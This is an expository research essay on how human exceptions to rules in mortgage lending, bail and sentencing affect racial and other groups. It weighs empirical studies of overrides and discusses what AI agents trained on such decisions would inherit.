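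The reversal depends on three conditions. The model has to know each person's group or infer it from other details, so the proxies that pass on bias from human decisions also allow outcomes to correct it. If the proxies are imperfect, the effect can go either way. The outcomes also have to be recorded fairly, and the bias has to take the form of a higher standard for one group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case that fails this last condition, in which a manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interview badly. A model trained on how his employees perform would underrate women.

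This offers little reassurance to anyone who trains an agent on human exceptions. The models of DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues learned from people's decisions, so they belong in the second row of the table, where the model inherits the bias. Many exceptions also have no later outcome to learn from. A bank can find out whether a loan was repaid, but no later event shows whether a shop was right to take back a torn shirt. Even a bank that normally rejects applicants with scores below 580 can observe repayment only among the few it made exceptions for.

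### Whom a strict rule burdens

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simple rules also harm disadvantaged groups, so a bank that avoids the risks of learned exceptions by having none could still harm these groups. In their model, an organisation admits a fixed share of applicants, whose true merit depends on a set of characteristics but not on group membership. Fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the characteristics that lead to high merit. A simple rule ignores some of the characteristics, sorts applicants into broad categories and gives everyone in a category the same score.

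They prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule admits both better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group. To find it, they look for a category that contains disadvantaged applicants who are better than its average, or advantaged applicants who are worse. Giving those people their own category improves the ranking on both counts. In one of their examples, a college stops reading admissions essays, so disadvantaged students who write excellent essays can no longer benefit from them.

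Simple rules also make prejudice more useful for prediction. If fewer disadvantaged applicants write strong essays, a college that stops reading essays can predict better by counting a disadvantaged background against applicants, which it had no reason to do when it read the essays.

A credit cutoff is a very simple rule that discards information about applicants. An exception for someone whose score fell in a downturn restores some of that information, much as reading the essay would. If members of one group are more often in that position, a bank that refuses every exception will hurt them most, even though it treats everyone with a score of 579 identically. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove only that a better rule exists. Loan officers who make exceptions for people they like aren't applying that rule, and neither is a model that copies them.

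### Writing the exceptions into the rule

The remaining option is to decide in advance which exceptions the bank will make and write them down, much as the American housing department did with its second tier for mortgage borrowers. A business lender's written policy could be to approve applicants with scores from 560 to 579 if their score fell during a local downturn and they had missed no payments before the downturn. The strict rule-following that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues set out to correct would then be useful, because the agent would apply the exception to everyone.

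Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive reasonably is a standard, because someone has to decide in each case what counts as reasonable. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes the law professor Louis Kaplow, who wrote in 1992 that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule therefore pays off when it governs many similar decisions. If a clause costs $20,000 to draft and saves $10 of staff time per application, the bank recovers the cost after 2,000 applications.

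AI weakens this argument from cost, because an agent can apply a standard to thousands of files cheaply. But written exceptions have advantages that don't depend on cost. Applicants can read the clause and see whether they qualify, so those who wouldn't think to ask for a favour don't lose out. Before it refuses anyone, the bank can check whether the clause would help one group more than another. And an officer who follows the clause has less room for favouritism. On Schauer's continuum, an agent that has learned to make exceptions moves the bank towards deciding case by case, perhaps without anyone at the bank choosing that.

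DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained models to be more flexible, but they say strictly following rules may be preferable when exceptions could have serious legal consequences or affect a wider population. Bank lending plausibly meets both conditions.

The main objection is that people often can't write down what makes an exception a good one. Bridgewater's investors found their decisions easy to make but hard to explain. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, points out that people constantly judge what is reasonable, and asks whether models can learn to predict those judgments. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* argues that AI agents should learn standards instead of rules, which are too brittle for agents that encounter far more situations than anyone can list. A bank could add "or other compelling circumstances" to its clause, but then someone has to decide what is compelling,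 and favouritism can return. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result also applies, since a short list of written exceptions is still a simple rule.

Courts have long followed earlier decisions as a compromise between written rules and unexplained judgment, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could reason in a similar way. A precedent governs a new case when the two share the facts that mattered, and courts can revise it, as the US Supreme Court did when it replaced its "clear and present danger" test for punishing speech. A bank could keep a file of approved exceptions with reasons and require its agent to cite one. Staff could then remove bad precedents. But if officers had mostly granted exceptions to white applicants, the file would describe those applicants' circumstances in detail and contain little about anyone else's.

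Researchers can already measure whether a model applies rules too rigidly or uses discretion too loosely. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a judgment that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported grounds. The researchers checked which of the three was closest to the model's outcome.

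GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 120 of 128 test cases, to the rigid judgment in seven, and to the unsupported judgment in one. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, came closest to the court in only 70, and 39 of its 58 misses were closest to the unsupported judgment. Like GPT-5.6, the other commercial models leaned towards rigidity when they missed, but there were so few misses that the strength of this tendency is uncertain.

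Tu and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They had the smaller model establish each element of the offence separately, and gave it lessons from earlier cases about how courts respond to particular circumstances. It then came closest to the court in 109 cases. Its mistakes became more rigid without the lessons and less grounded in the law without the separate elements. This suggests written criteria and learned judgment can correct each other's faults. But the test counts the court's decision as correct, so a system that copied a court's favouritism would score well.

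### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. Do people grant exceptions at different rates to groups whose cases are alike? Records from lending, courts and hiring can help, provided they include most of what the decision-maker knew.

2. How much of a human gap survives once the group is missing from the files? Researchers could train a model on decisions with a known gap and run matched-pair tests before and after. If the gap barely changes, hiding race or sex is not much of a safeguard.

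3. Does the gap grow or disappear when the agent always gives the likelier answer? The examples above show that either can happen. It depends on how often real exception decisions are close to an even split, which a bank could count in its own records.

4. Do models trained on outcomes treat groups more equally than models trained on decisions? To find out, a lender could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and see who repays, including people its officers would have refused.

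5. How many good exceptions can people write down in advance? Staff could draft criteria from half of a bank's past exceptions and apply them to the other half. If the exceptions that the criteria missed went to people who repaid well, the officers knew something they couldn't put into words. If they went mostly to one group and those borrowers repaid badly, the criteria left out favouritism.

6. Who loses if an organisation stops making exceptions? The answer could differ between a bank whose officers mainly help customers they know and one whose officers mainly help people with unusual credit histories.

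7. Can auditors find a gap that they don't already know about? Researchers could train several agents, give some of them a hidden preference for one group, and ask outside auditors to pick those out using only the access a regulator would have.

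## Who benefits when loan officers override scores

Mortgages offer the best evidence on whether loan officers make exceptions equally for all applicants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires nearly all American lenders to report their mortgage applications, including those they refused, and each applicant's race. Since 2018, most lenders have also had to report the applicant's credit score and what a computer program recommended. Researchers with access to the confidential records can therefore compare the program's recommendation with the lender's decision.

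### From application to decision

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the usual mortgage application process. A loan officer or a website first checks the borrower's credit score and stated income, and people who look unlikely to qualify may give up. The loan officer helps the others submit the right pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements. The lender then enters the application into an automated underwriting system, a program that recommends whether to approve the loan. The most common one belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The system considers credit history, debts, savings, down payment size and similar factors, but it can't use race or proxies for race such as the neighbourhood.

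An underwriter, who works in a separate department from the loan officer, makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow the recommendation. In a harsh, or high-side, override, the underwriter refuses an application the program accepted, perhaps because the lender couldn't verify the applicant's income or has stricter rules of its own. In a lenient, or low-side, override, the underwriter approves an application the program rejected, perhaps because the applicant has a good explanation for a problem on their credit record.

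Staff also have discretion before and after this decision. Loan officers choose how much help to give with the paperwork, and some lenders let them reduce the price of a loan. According to the FDIC's *Implementing a Fair Lending Action Plan to Manage Discretion in Credit Decisions*, staff may also have discretion in loan servicing and debt collection.

### How nine points became two

Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million applications for standard 30-year mortgages from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The automated systems, which didn't consider race, failed to recommend 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. If lenders had followed the systems' recommendations, the gap would have been about as large. One reason for the gap is that Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants.

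The researchers then used regression to estimate the gap between applicants who were alike in other recorded ways. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap fell from 9.1 percentage points to 4.3. It fell to 2 points among those who also applied to the same lender and had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and down payments. The equivalent gaps were 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants. In a landmark study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

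Bhutta and colleagues argue that at least part of the remaining 2 points reflects risks missing from their records. The automated systems rejected Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with similar records. Since the systems couldn't use race, they must have used other information, such as lower savings. But this doesn't explain the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the systems treated them almost the same as similar white applicants.

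The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders and found that those stricter with white applicants had larger racial gaps. The Black-white gap was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third. This would make sense if strict lenders demanded more savings and Black applicants had less. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that the stricter standards did reduce risk.

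However, bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose underwriters at every lender are a fifth more likely to refuse a Black applicant than a similar white one. A lender that refuses 5% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refuses 20% would have a gap of 4.

The 2 points could also be an underestimate, because the regression doesn't account for how each file was put together. If a loan officer gives a Black applicant less help documenting their income, the application looks riskier and the refusal seems justified. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this by comparing the incomes borrowers reported in a survey with the lenders' figures. They found no sign that lenders understated the incomes of minority borrowers, but the survey covered only people who had got a mortgage.

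### Why another study found a gap of 7.8 points

García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, report a much larger gap. They analysed more than 30 million mortgage applications for home purchases between 2018 and 2024. Lenders refused 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants. After they accounted for the lender and the applicant's finances, the gap was still 7.8 percentage points.

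The public data García and Garriga use leaves out credit scores. They say the unexplained gap probably reflects credit scores, savings and job stability, as well as possible unequal treatment. In their abstract, they say the recorded details explain at most 41% of the gap, but in their introduction they put the limit at 30%.

Bhutta and colleagues' results show how much the missing information matters, because they estimated the gap several times with more details each time:

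| What the comparison takes into account | Black-white gap in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 |
| Income, loan size, location and other older data | 8.4 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 |
| Also debts relative to income, and loan relative to home value | 3.2 |
| Also which lender it was | 2.7 |
| The same, for applications that went through a main automated system | 2.4 |
| Also the automated recommendation | 2.0 |

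Adding credit scores alone reduced the gap by 3.4 points. García and Garriga's estimate doesn't exactly match any row because they had data on debts and home values but not on credit scores. Their period also includes the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023, when refusals became more common, and they started from a larger raw gap of about 15 points. Even so, the missing credit scores are probably the main reason for the difference.

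The 2-point estimate is therefore the better guide to how differently lenders treat similar applicants, but it doesn't capture earlier discrimination. Someone who lost a job because of their race and then missed some payments will have a lower credit score, and both the program and the underwriter will count that score against them.

### Overrides in each direction

Bhutta and colleagues also split the applications by what the program recommended. The approval rate among applications that the program rejected approximates how often lenders made exceptions. Lenders approved roughly 40% of these 570,000 or so applications. Black applicants were 3 percentage points less likely to be approved than similar white applicants, and the gap was 2.8 points for Asian applicants and 2 points for Hispanic applicants.

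Lenders refused about 7% of the 8.4 million applications that the programs accepted, with a Black-white gap of 1.8 points. This gap is smaller than the 3-point gap among applications the programs rejected, but it affects many more people. Out of 1,000 Black applicants, the programs accepted about 860 and rejected about 140. The 1.8-point gap means about 15 extra refusals among the 860, while the 3-point gap means about four among the 140. A bank that examined only its lenient overrides would miss most of these extra refusals.

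Some of those 15 refusals may not have involved an underwriter's personal judgment. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. For Black applicants, they also often cited credit history or debts, even though the researchers had compared people with similar credit scores and debts. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that do this often.

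HUD investigated lenient overrides in a case against First-Citizens Bank that ended in a 2016 agreement. According to Ncontracts, which sells compliance software to banks, HUD examined mortgages that staff had approved after the automated system declined them, and alleged that the bank had favoured white applicants without sufficient justification. LexBlog, apparently describing the same case, traces the complaint to a review of the bank's 2010 data, about six years before the settlement.

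Subject to Inquiry's *BancorpSouth Bank Agrees to Pay More Than $10 Million to Settle Charges* (2016) describes another case, at a bank with two lending departments. Staff in one had almost no discretion over approvals and prices, while staff in the other had a lot. The US Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) alleged that this discretion led to racial disparities. From 2011 to 2013, the bank refused Black applicants for first mortgages 2.2 times as often as would have been expected if they had been white. For second mortgages, the figure was 2.9 times.

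The Justice Department alleged that even the department with little discretion required employees to refuse minority applicants more quickly than similar white applicants. According to the CFPB, the bank also told employees not to offer these applicants help that might have improved their chances. If the allegations were right, restricting who could approve a loan didn't ensure equal treatment, because applicants still depended on staff for help.

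### The loan officer's own race

Loan officers don't make the final decision, but they can influence it. In *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, Frame, Huang and colleagues (2021) matched about 5.65 million home purchase applications to the officers who handled them and inferred each officer's race or ethnicity from their name and office location. Minorities made up about 15% of loan officers but 39% of the US labour force.

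In the study, an application was "high-discretion" if lenders approved fewer than 90% of applications with the same automated result. About 14% of applications met this definition. When white officers handled them, minority applicants were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be approved than similar white applicants. With minority officers, the gap was 1.2 points smaller. For the other 86% of applications, where the automated recommendation left less room for discretion, the gap was about 1 point and the officer's race made no clear difference.

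Stronger minority applicants might choose minority loan officers, so Frame and colleagues used work schedules to account for this. If minority officers had handled many of a branch's applications on recent Tuesdays, someone who applied on a Tuesday was more likely to get a minority officer by chance. The results were similar, and if anything slightly stronger.

Frame and colleagues found that, in government-insured loans, minority borrowers with white officers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to default than similar white borrowers with the same officer. With minority officers, the difference disappeared. Simple dislike of minority applicants doesn't fit this evidence, because officers who disliked them would hold them to a higher standard, and the minority borrowers who got loans should then default less often.

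The researchers think minority officers know more about minority applicants than the application form shows, and can better judge whose case is worth extra work. For example, they may know when to look for documents that prove a second source of income. The effect was strongest for low-income borrowers and at small banks, where this kind of knowledge probably matters most. It was weaker when the white officers had more experience.

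In the World Bank's *Disparities in consumer credit*, Erica Jiang, Yeonjoon Lee and Will Shuo Liu report similar results. Minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be refused with a minority officer than with a white one. Asian applicants were 4.2% less likely to be refused with an Asian officer, and Hispanic applicants 1.8% less likely with a Hispanic officer. Automated underwriting increased white officers' lending to minority borrowers but reduced the advantage of having a minority officer. The two teams later published a joint study, Frame, Huang and colleagues (2025), so their results aren't two independent confirmations.

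An agent trained on loan officers' decisions would learn mostly from white officers. If Frame and colleagues are right, these officers were worse at recognising which minority applicants deserved exceptions. The agent could therefore disadvantage minority applicants even if none of the officers was prejudiced.

### Discounts for some borrowers

A lender can also make an exception on price, for example by lowering an interest rate to match a competitor's offer. In 2021 the CFPB reported that mortgage lenders had discriminated against Black and female borrowers when granting these exceptions. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 30* (2023) describes further examinations that found statistically significant disparities by race, national origin, sex or age. Examiners found no legitimate reason for these disparities.

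Some lenders allowed loan officers to request a discount without proof of a competing offer. Others let officers grant discounts up to a certain size on their own and didn't record them as exceptions. Even lenders with stricter rules failed to check whether officers were coaching only some customers on how to get a discount.

The CFPB didn't name the lenders or publish the size of the disparities. NBC Chicago reports that Wells Fargo received an official notice about its discounts, but it is unclear whether the regulator was concerned about discrimination or careless oversight.

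Bhutta and colleagues, by contrast, found very small differences in interest rates. Black borrowers paid 0.01 percentage points more than similar white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.02 points more. These differences add $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

Both findings could be right, because average rates can be nearly equal even when exceptions are not. If 10% of white borrowers and 6% of Black borrowers got a discount of 0.25 percentage points, average interest rates would differ by only 0.01 percentage points, even though white borrowers got discounts two-thirds more often. Each borrower who missed out would pay about $28 more a month on a $200,000 loan at the rates of the time. A lender would have to count its discounts, rather than compare average prices, to find this pattern.

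### What happened when lenders automated

The Paycheck Protection Program, which gave American small businesses emergency loans during the pandemic, makes it easier to separate bias from risk. The government guaranteed the loans in full and based their size on each firm's payroll, so private lenders had no reason to worry about defaults. But they received far more applications than they could handle, so they had to choose which firms to serve first.

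In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied small banks that automated their processing while the program was running. Before automation, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that didn't automate. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching firms in different places, since automation makes both cheaper to serve. Among firms with similar characteristics, the increase was still 4.3 points. The increase was larger in areas with more racial prejudice, which suggests that automation removed some biased human choices.

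The researchers also looked at about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from a conventional lender. There was no gap at fintechs, which are highly automated online lenders. Being sent to a conventional lender also made Black-owned firms 5.8 points more likely to end up without any loan.

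This is the strongest evidence in lending that human discretion itself widens racial gaps, because applicants couldn't choose the type of lender and default risk didn't matter. But it comes from an unusual emergency, and staff were deciding whose application to process, not whether to waive a credit rule.

Automation doesn't show the same benefit in mortgage lending. Bhutta and colleagues found that the Black-white gap in refusal rates was 1.9 percentage points larger at fintech lenders than at others. Fintechs also refused more applicants overall, so stricter standards may explain some of the difference. Still, the finding shows that removing face-to-face contact isn't enough to close the gap.

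The small banks automated paperwork, and the mortgage systems use statistical models of default. Neither kind of automation learned from loan officers' exceptions, and both reduced the role of human judgment. An agent trained on loan officers' decisions would bring that judgment back.

### Approval, price or help

Unequal help may affect more applicants than unequal overrides do. Frame and colleagues found that minority applicants with white officers were 2.1 points less likely to complete their applications than similar white applicants. With minority officers, the gap was 1.5 points smaller. The 2.1-point gap applies to all applications, while the 2.9-point gap in approvals applies only to the 14% that were high-discretion, so it averages about 0.4 points across all completed applications. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't account for credit scores in unfinished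 applications.

Borrowers' own accounts also point to unequal help. In a national survey that Bhutta and colleagues analysed, 21% of people who had got a mortgage said they had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to report this than similar white borrowers. But the researchers found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers from applying.

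Human discretion therefore seems to widen racial gaps in credit, but mostly by a few percentage points where researchers can measure it. The best estimate of the gap in lenient mortgage overrides is about 3 points, and unrecorded differences in risk could explain some of it. With exception rates near 40%, a lender would need roughly 4,000 such decisions from each group to detect a 3-point gap reliably.

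Unequal help creates a different problem for an agent, because it changes the application before anyone decides on it. Suppose two applicants both have a second job, but only one has a loan officer who asks for proof of the extra income. That applicant's file will look stronger, so an agent that treated every file consistently and knew nothing about race would still favour them.

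## Who benefits when judges depart from risk scores and sentencing guidelines

Many American judges receive a recommendation before they decide a case, so researchers can see when judges depart from it and for whom. Court records also have an advantage over mortgage records because some courts assign cases to judges almost at random. This helps researchers distinguish a judge who is harsh with everyone from one who is harsher with particular groups.

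### Kentucky's bail recommendation

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home until the trial. These can include money bail, a sum the defendant has to put up to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

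From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky officials scored defendants with twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a past conviction for a minor offence added two. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the score, and at first nobody advised them how to use it.

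In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into those two levels, but judges had been granting bail without money in only 32% of them. After the change, a judge who demanded money from a defendant with a score of 13 was overriding the recommendation to be harsher. According to The Intercept (2020), judges face no penalty for ignoring the scores.

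*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change as a natural experiment. Only defendants with scores below 14 got the new recommendation, so the high-risk group shows what would probably have happened without it. For example, if lenient bail had become 20 percentage points more common below the cutoff and 5 points more common above it, Albright would have attributed the 15-point difference to the recommendation.

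Across about 142,000 cases, recommending lenient bail increased its use by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low-risk and moderate-risk Black and white defendants received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 points more likely to receive it. All of these defendants had the same lenient recommendation, so the gap arose because judges overrode it more often for Black defendants.

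Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high risk scores.

Even the 3.3 points may not be fair. Black defendants in Kentucky scored higher mainly because they had more missed court dates and serious convictions, but a criminal record partly reflects where police look for crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) tested an algorithm in New York City that had no information on race. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 points more often than for Black defendants who posed the same risk. A lenient override for a Black defendant can therefore correct an error in the score.

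### Harsh judges or unequal ones

Most of the racial gap in the Kentucky overrides comes from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black defendants worse than white ones. Kentucky elects its judges, and they usually stay in the same county. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. When Albright compared white and Black defendants who came before the same judge, the 8-point difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75%. The remaining 2 points or so could easily be chance.

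Suppose a rural judge has 950 white and 50 Black defendants and grants lenient bail to 60% of each group. A city judge has 600 white and 400 Black defendants and grants it to 40% of each. Each judge treats the two groups the same, but across both courts, 52% of white defendants get lenient bail and only 42% of Black defendants do.

An agent trained on these two judges' decisions could reproduce the whole gap without any information about race, as long as the files named the county. If it always gave the more likely answer, the gap would grow to 50 points, much as it grew in the earlier postcode example. The gap would disappear if nothing in the files revealed the county, so hiding the county would work much better here than hiding race.

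Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame, but less so in racially mixed places. If someone released without money bail commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature's advice, but voters in some counties may not accept that. She also checked judges' experience, local crime rates and how competitive their elections were, and none explained the pattern. The pattern lost statistical significance once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so it may instead be a difference between rural and urban counties.

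The race results come from the March 2024 version of the paper. Albright (2025) leaves them out, and Albright's current abstract doesn't mention race either. The newer version also lowers the estimate of the recommendation's effect on cases near the cutoff from 50% to 30–40%. The 2011 law introduced the recommendation and also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had apparently used in only about 80% of cases before. This complicates both the estimate and the race results, since judges may have differed in how they reacted to the levels as well as to the recommendation.

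The main conclusion doesn't depend on that draft, because Megan Stevenson had already studied the same law and found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient. When she compared defendants within the same court, the law no longer had an effect on racial gaps. According to The Intercept, she also found that more than half of the law's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that judges in Virginia vary just as widely in how closely they follow risk scores.

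### The few judges who improve on the algorithm

An override can also be a good decision, because a judge may know something the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how often overrides improve on the score, using 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers could evaluate their decisions against a clear standard.

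The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have got into trouble if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. The researchers based those estimates on lenient judges' cases, which they could do because cases reached the judges almost at random and some judges released nearly everyone.

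Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that this figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which implies that the defendants they jailed were on average less likely to miss court or be arrested again than those they released. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% shares in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

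To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided the 62 into a more skilled and a less skilled group. They counted a judge as less skilled only if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, so the more skilled group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, political affiliation, race and sex didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. The only predictor was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

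The skilled and less skilled judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to demand money bail. The less skilled judges gave more weight to race, while the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and the defendant's finances. With so few judges, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance, but they fit the court records. Less skilled judges demanded money bail about 10 percentage points more often, and skilled judges more often ordered treatment or supervision.

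Among defendants who posed the same risk, the more accurate judges were also more likely to have a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm. About a third of all the judges had a smaller gap, and those judges' overrides reduced the disparity without eliminating it.

The same study found unequal treatment that differences between judges can't explain, because it compared each judge's decisions before and after a particular kind of case. Occasionally, a judge heard the case of someone accused of a killing, rape or similar crime while awaiting trial for something else. The judge usually hadn't released that person, and the crime revealed almost nothing about the next defendants. But over the following four shifts, judges released non-white defendants 10 percentage points less often, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. Most of the extra detentions were harsh overrides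 for defendants the algorithm had rated low-risk, and they didn't noticeably reduce misconduct. The skilled judges didn't react to these cases.

An agent that learned from such judges could avoid some of their faults. Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The model that imitated the less skilled judges did better than they did, probably because the irrelevant details that had swayed them did not affect the model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a similar result from another bail study, in which a model that predicted judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

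But the agent could also lose the judges' skill. The skilled judges did better than the model that imitated them because it lacked the extra information they used well. The two imitations performed almost identically. An organisation that trained an agent only on its best decision-makers would therefore gain little unless its files recorded what those people had noticed.

### Whom Virginia's judges spare

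Bail judges are supposed to consider only risk, but sentencing judges can also consider blame and mercy. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those with low scores avoid jail or prison. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, note that states have made such scores advisory, which leaves judges a lot of discretion. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, quote a Virginia judge who likened using the scores to going to psychics. They found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail received one.

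Youth was the strongest reason found for leniency. Judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to spare people under 23 from jail than older people with the same score and guideline sentence. Young people with low scores were less likely to get a harsh override, and those with high scores were more likely to get a lenient one. Overall, 44% of low scorers and 16% of high scorers avoided jail. Women and unemployed people also received more leniency.

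The judges don't seem to have been correcting mistakes in the scores. Stevenson and Doleac built their own measure of the risk of reoffending, and it didn't predict when judges departed from the official scores. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have long considered them less to blame for their crimes.

In a simulation where judges always followed the risk scores, the chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points for young people relative to older ones. When judges could make exceptions, it rose by only 4 points. If an audit found that an agent trained on these judges' decisions was more lenient with people under 23, that leniency would reflect a preference many judges would defend.

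The racial pattern would be harder to defend. Among high scorers, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to avoid jail than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The gap in lenient mortgage overrides was similar, but exceptions were much rarer here, so 3 points is nearly a fifth of the 16% exception rate, compared with less than a tenth of the 40% rate in mortgages. Among low scorers, the researchers found no clear racial difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a later version of the study, race robustly predicted departures from the recommendation, and those departures went against Black defendants.

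Racial gaps in sentencing didn't clearly change across Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. But among the judges who responded most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges excused more white defendants with high scores. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial gap widened because some judges ignored a lenient recommendation.

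Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Tulane calls the state's risk score AI, but Stevenson and Doleac describe it as a simple sum of points. A recommendation to avoid jail made judges more likely to spare low-risk offenders jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black offenders, who received 6% fewer alternatives to jail than similar white offenders and served about a month longer on average. The gap between men and women narrowed.

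Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. When judges accepted a recommendation to avoid jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with nearly 26% when they rejected it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges may have had good reasons for rejecting some recommendations. In that case, the people they jailed were riskier to begin with, and the higher rate would be a sign that some of the overrides were well informed. Jail itself could also make people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this among Virginia offenders near the cutoff.

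### When a score changes the meaning of poverty

A judge may see a defendant's poverty as a reason to be lenient or as a sign of danger. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, tested this on 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of the same case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively well off, and in whether the file included a risk assessment.

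The risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The researchers suggest that judges without the assessment saw poverty as making the crime more understandable, while those who had it were thinking about the future and took poverty as a sign that the defendant might offend again. The judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction didn't explain the result.

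The researchers assigned the versions at random, so, unlike in Kentucky, a difference between harsh and lenient judges is unlikely to explain the result. But the judges were deciding a hypothetical case.

The experiment also suggests that an agent trained on judges' exceptions would learn different lessons about the same poor defendant depending on whether the judges had seen a risk assessment. If a court collected its examples before it introduced a score and then gave the agent the score as well, the agent would treat defendants the way judges did without the score, even though judges who saw it would have reasoned differently.

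### Federal sentencing after Booker

In 1984 Congress created a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges, after studies found that similar offenders were getting very different sentences. The guidelines gave a narrow range, such as 8 to 14 months, based on the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's criminal record, and judges could depart from it only for specified reasons. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. This gave judges more discretion, and departures immediately became much more common.

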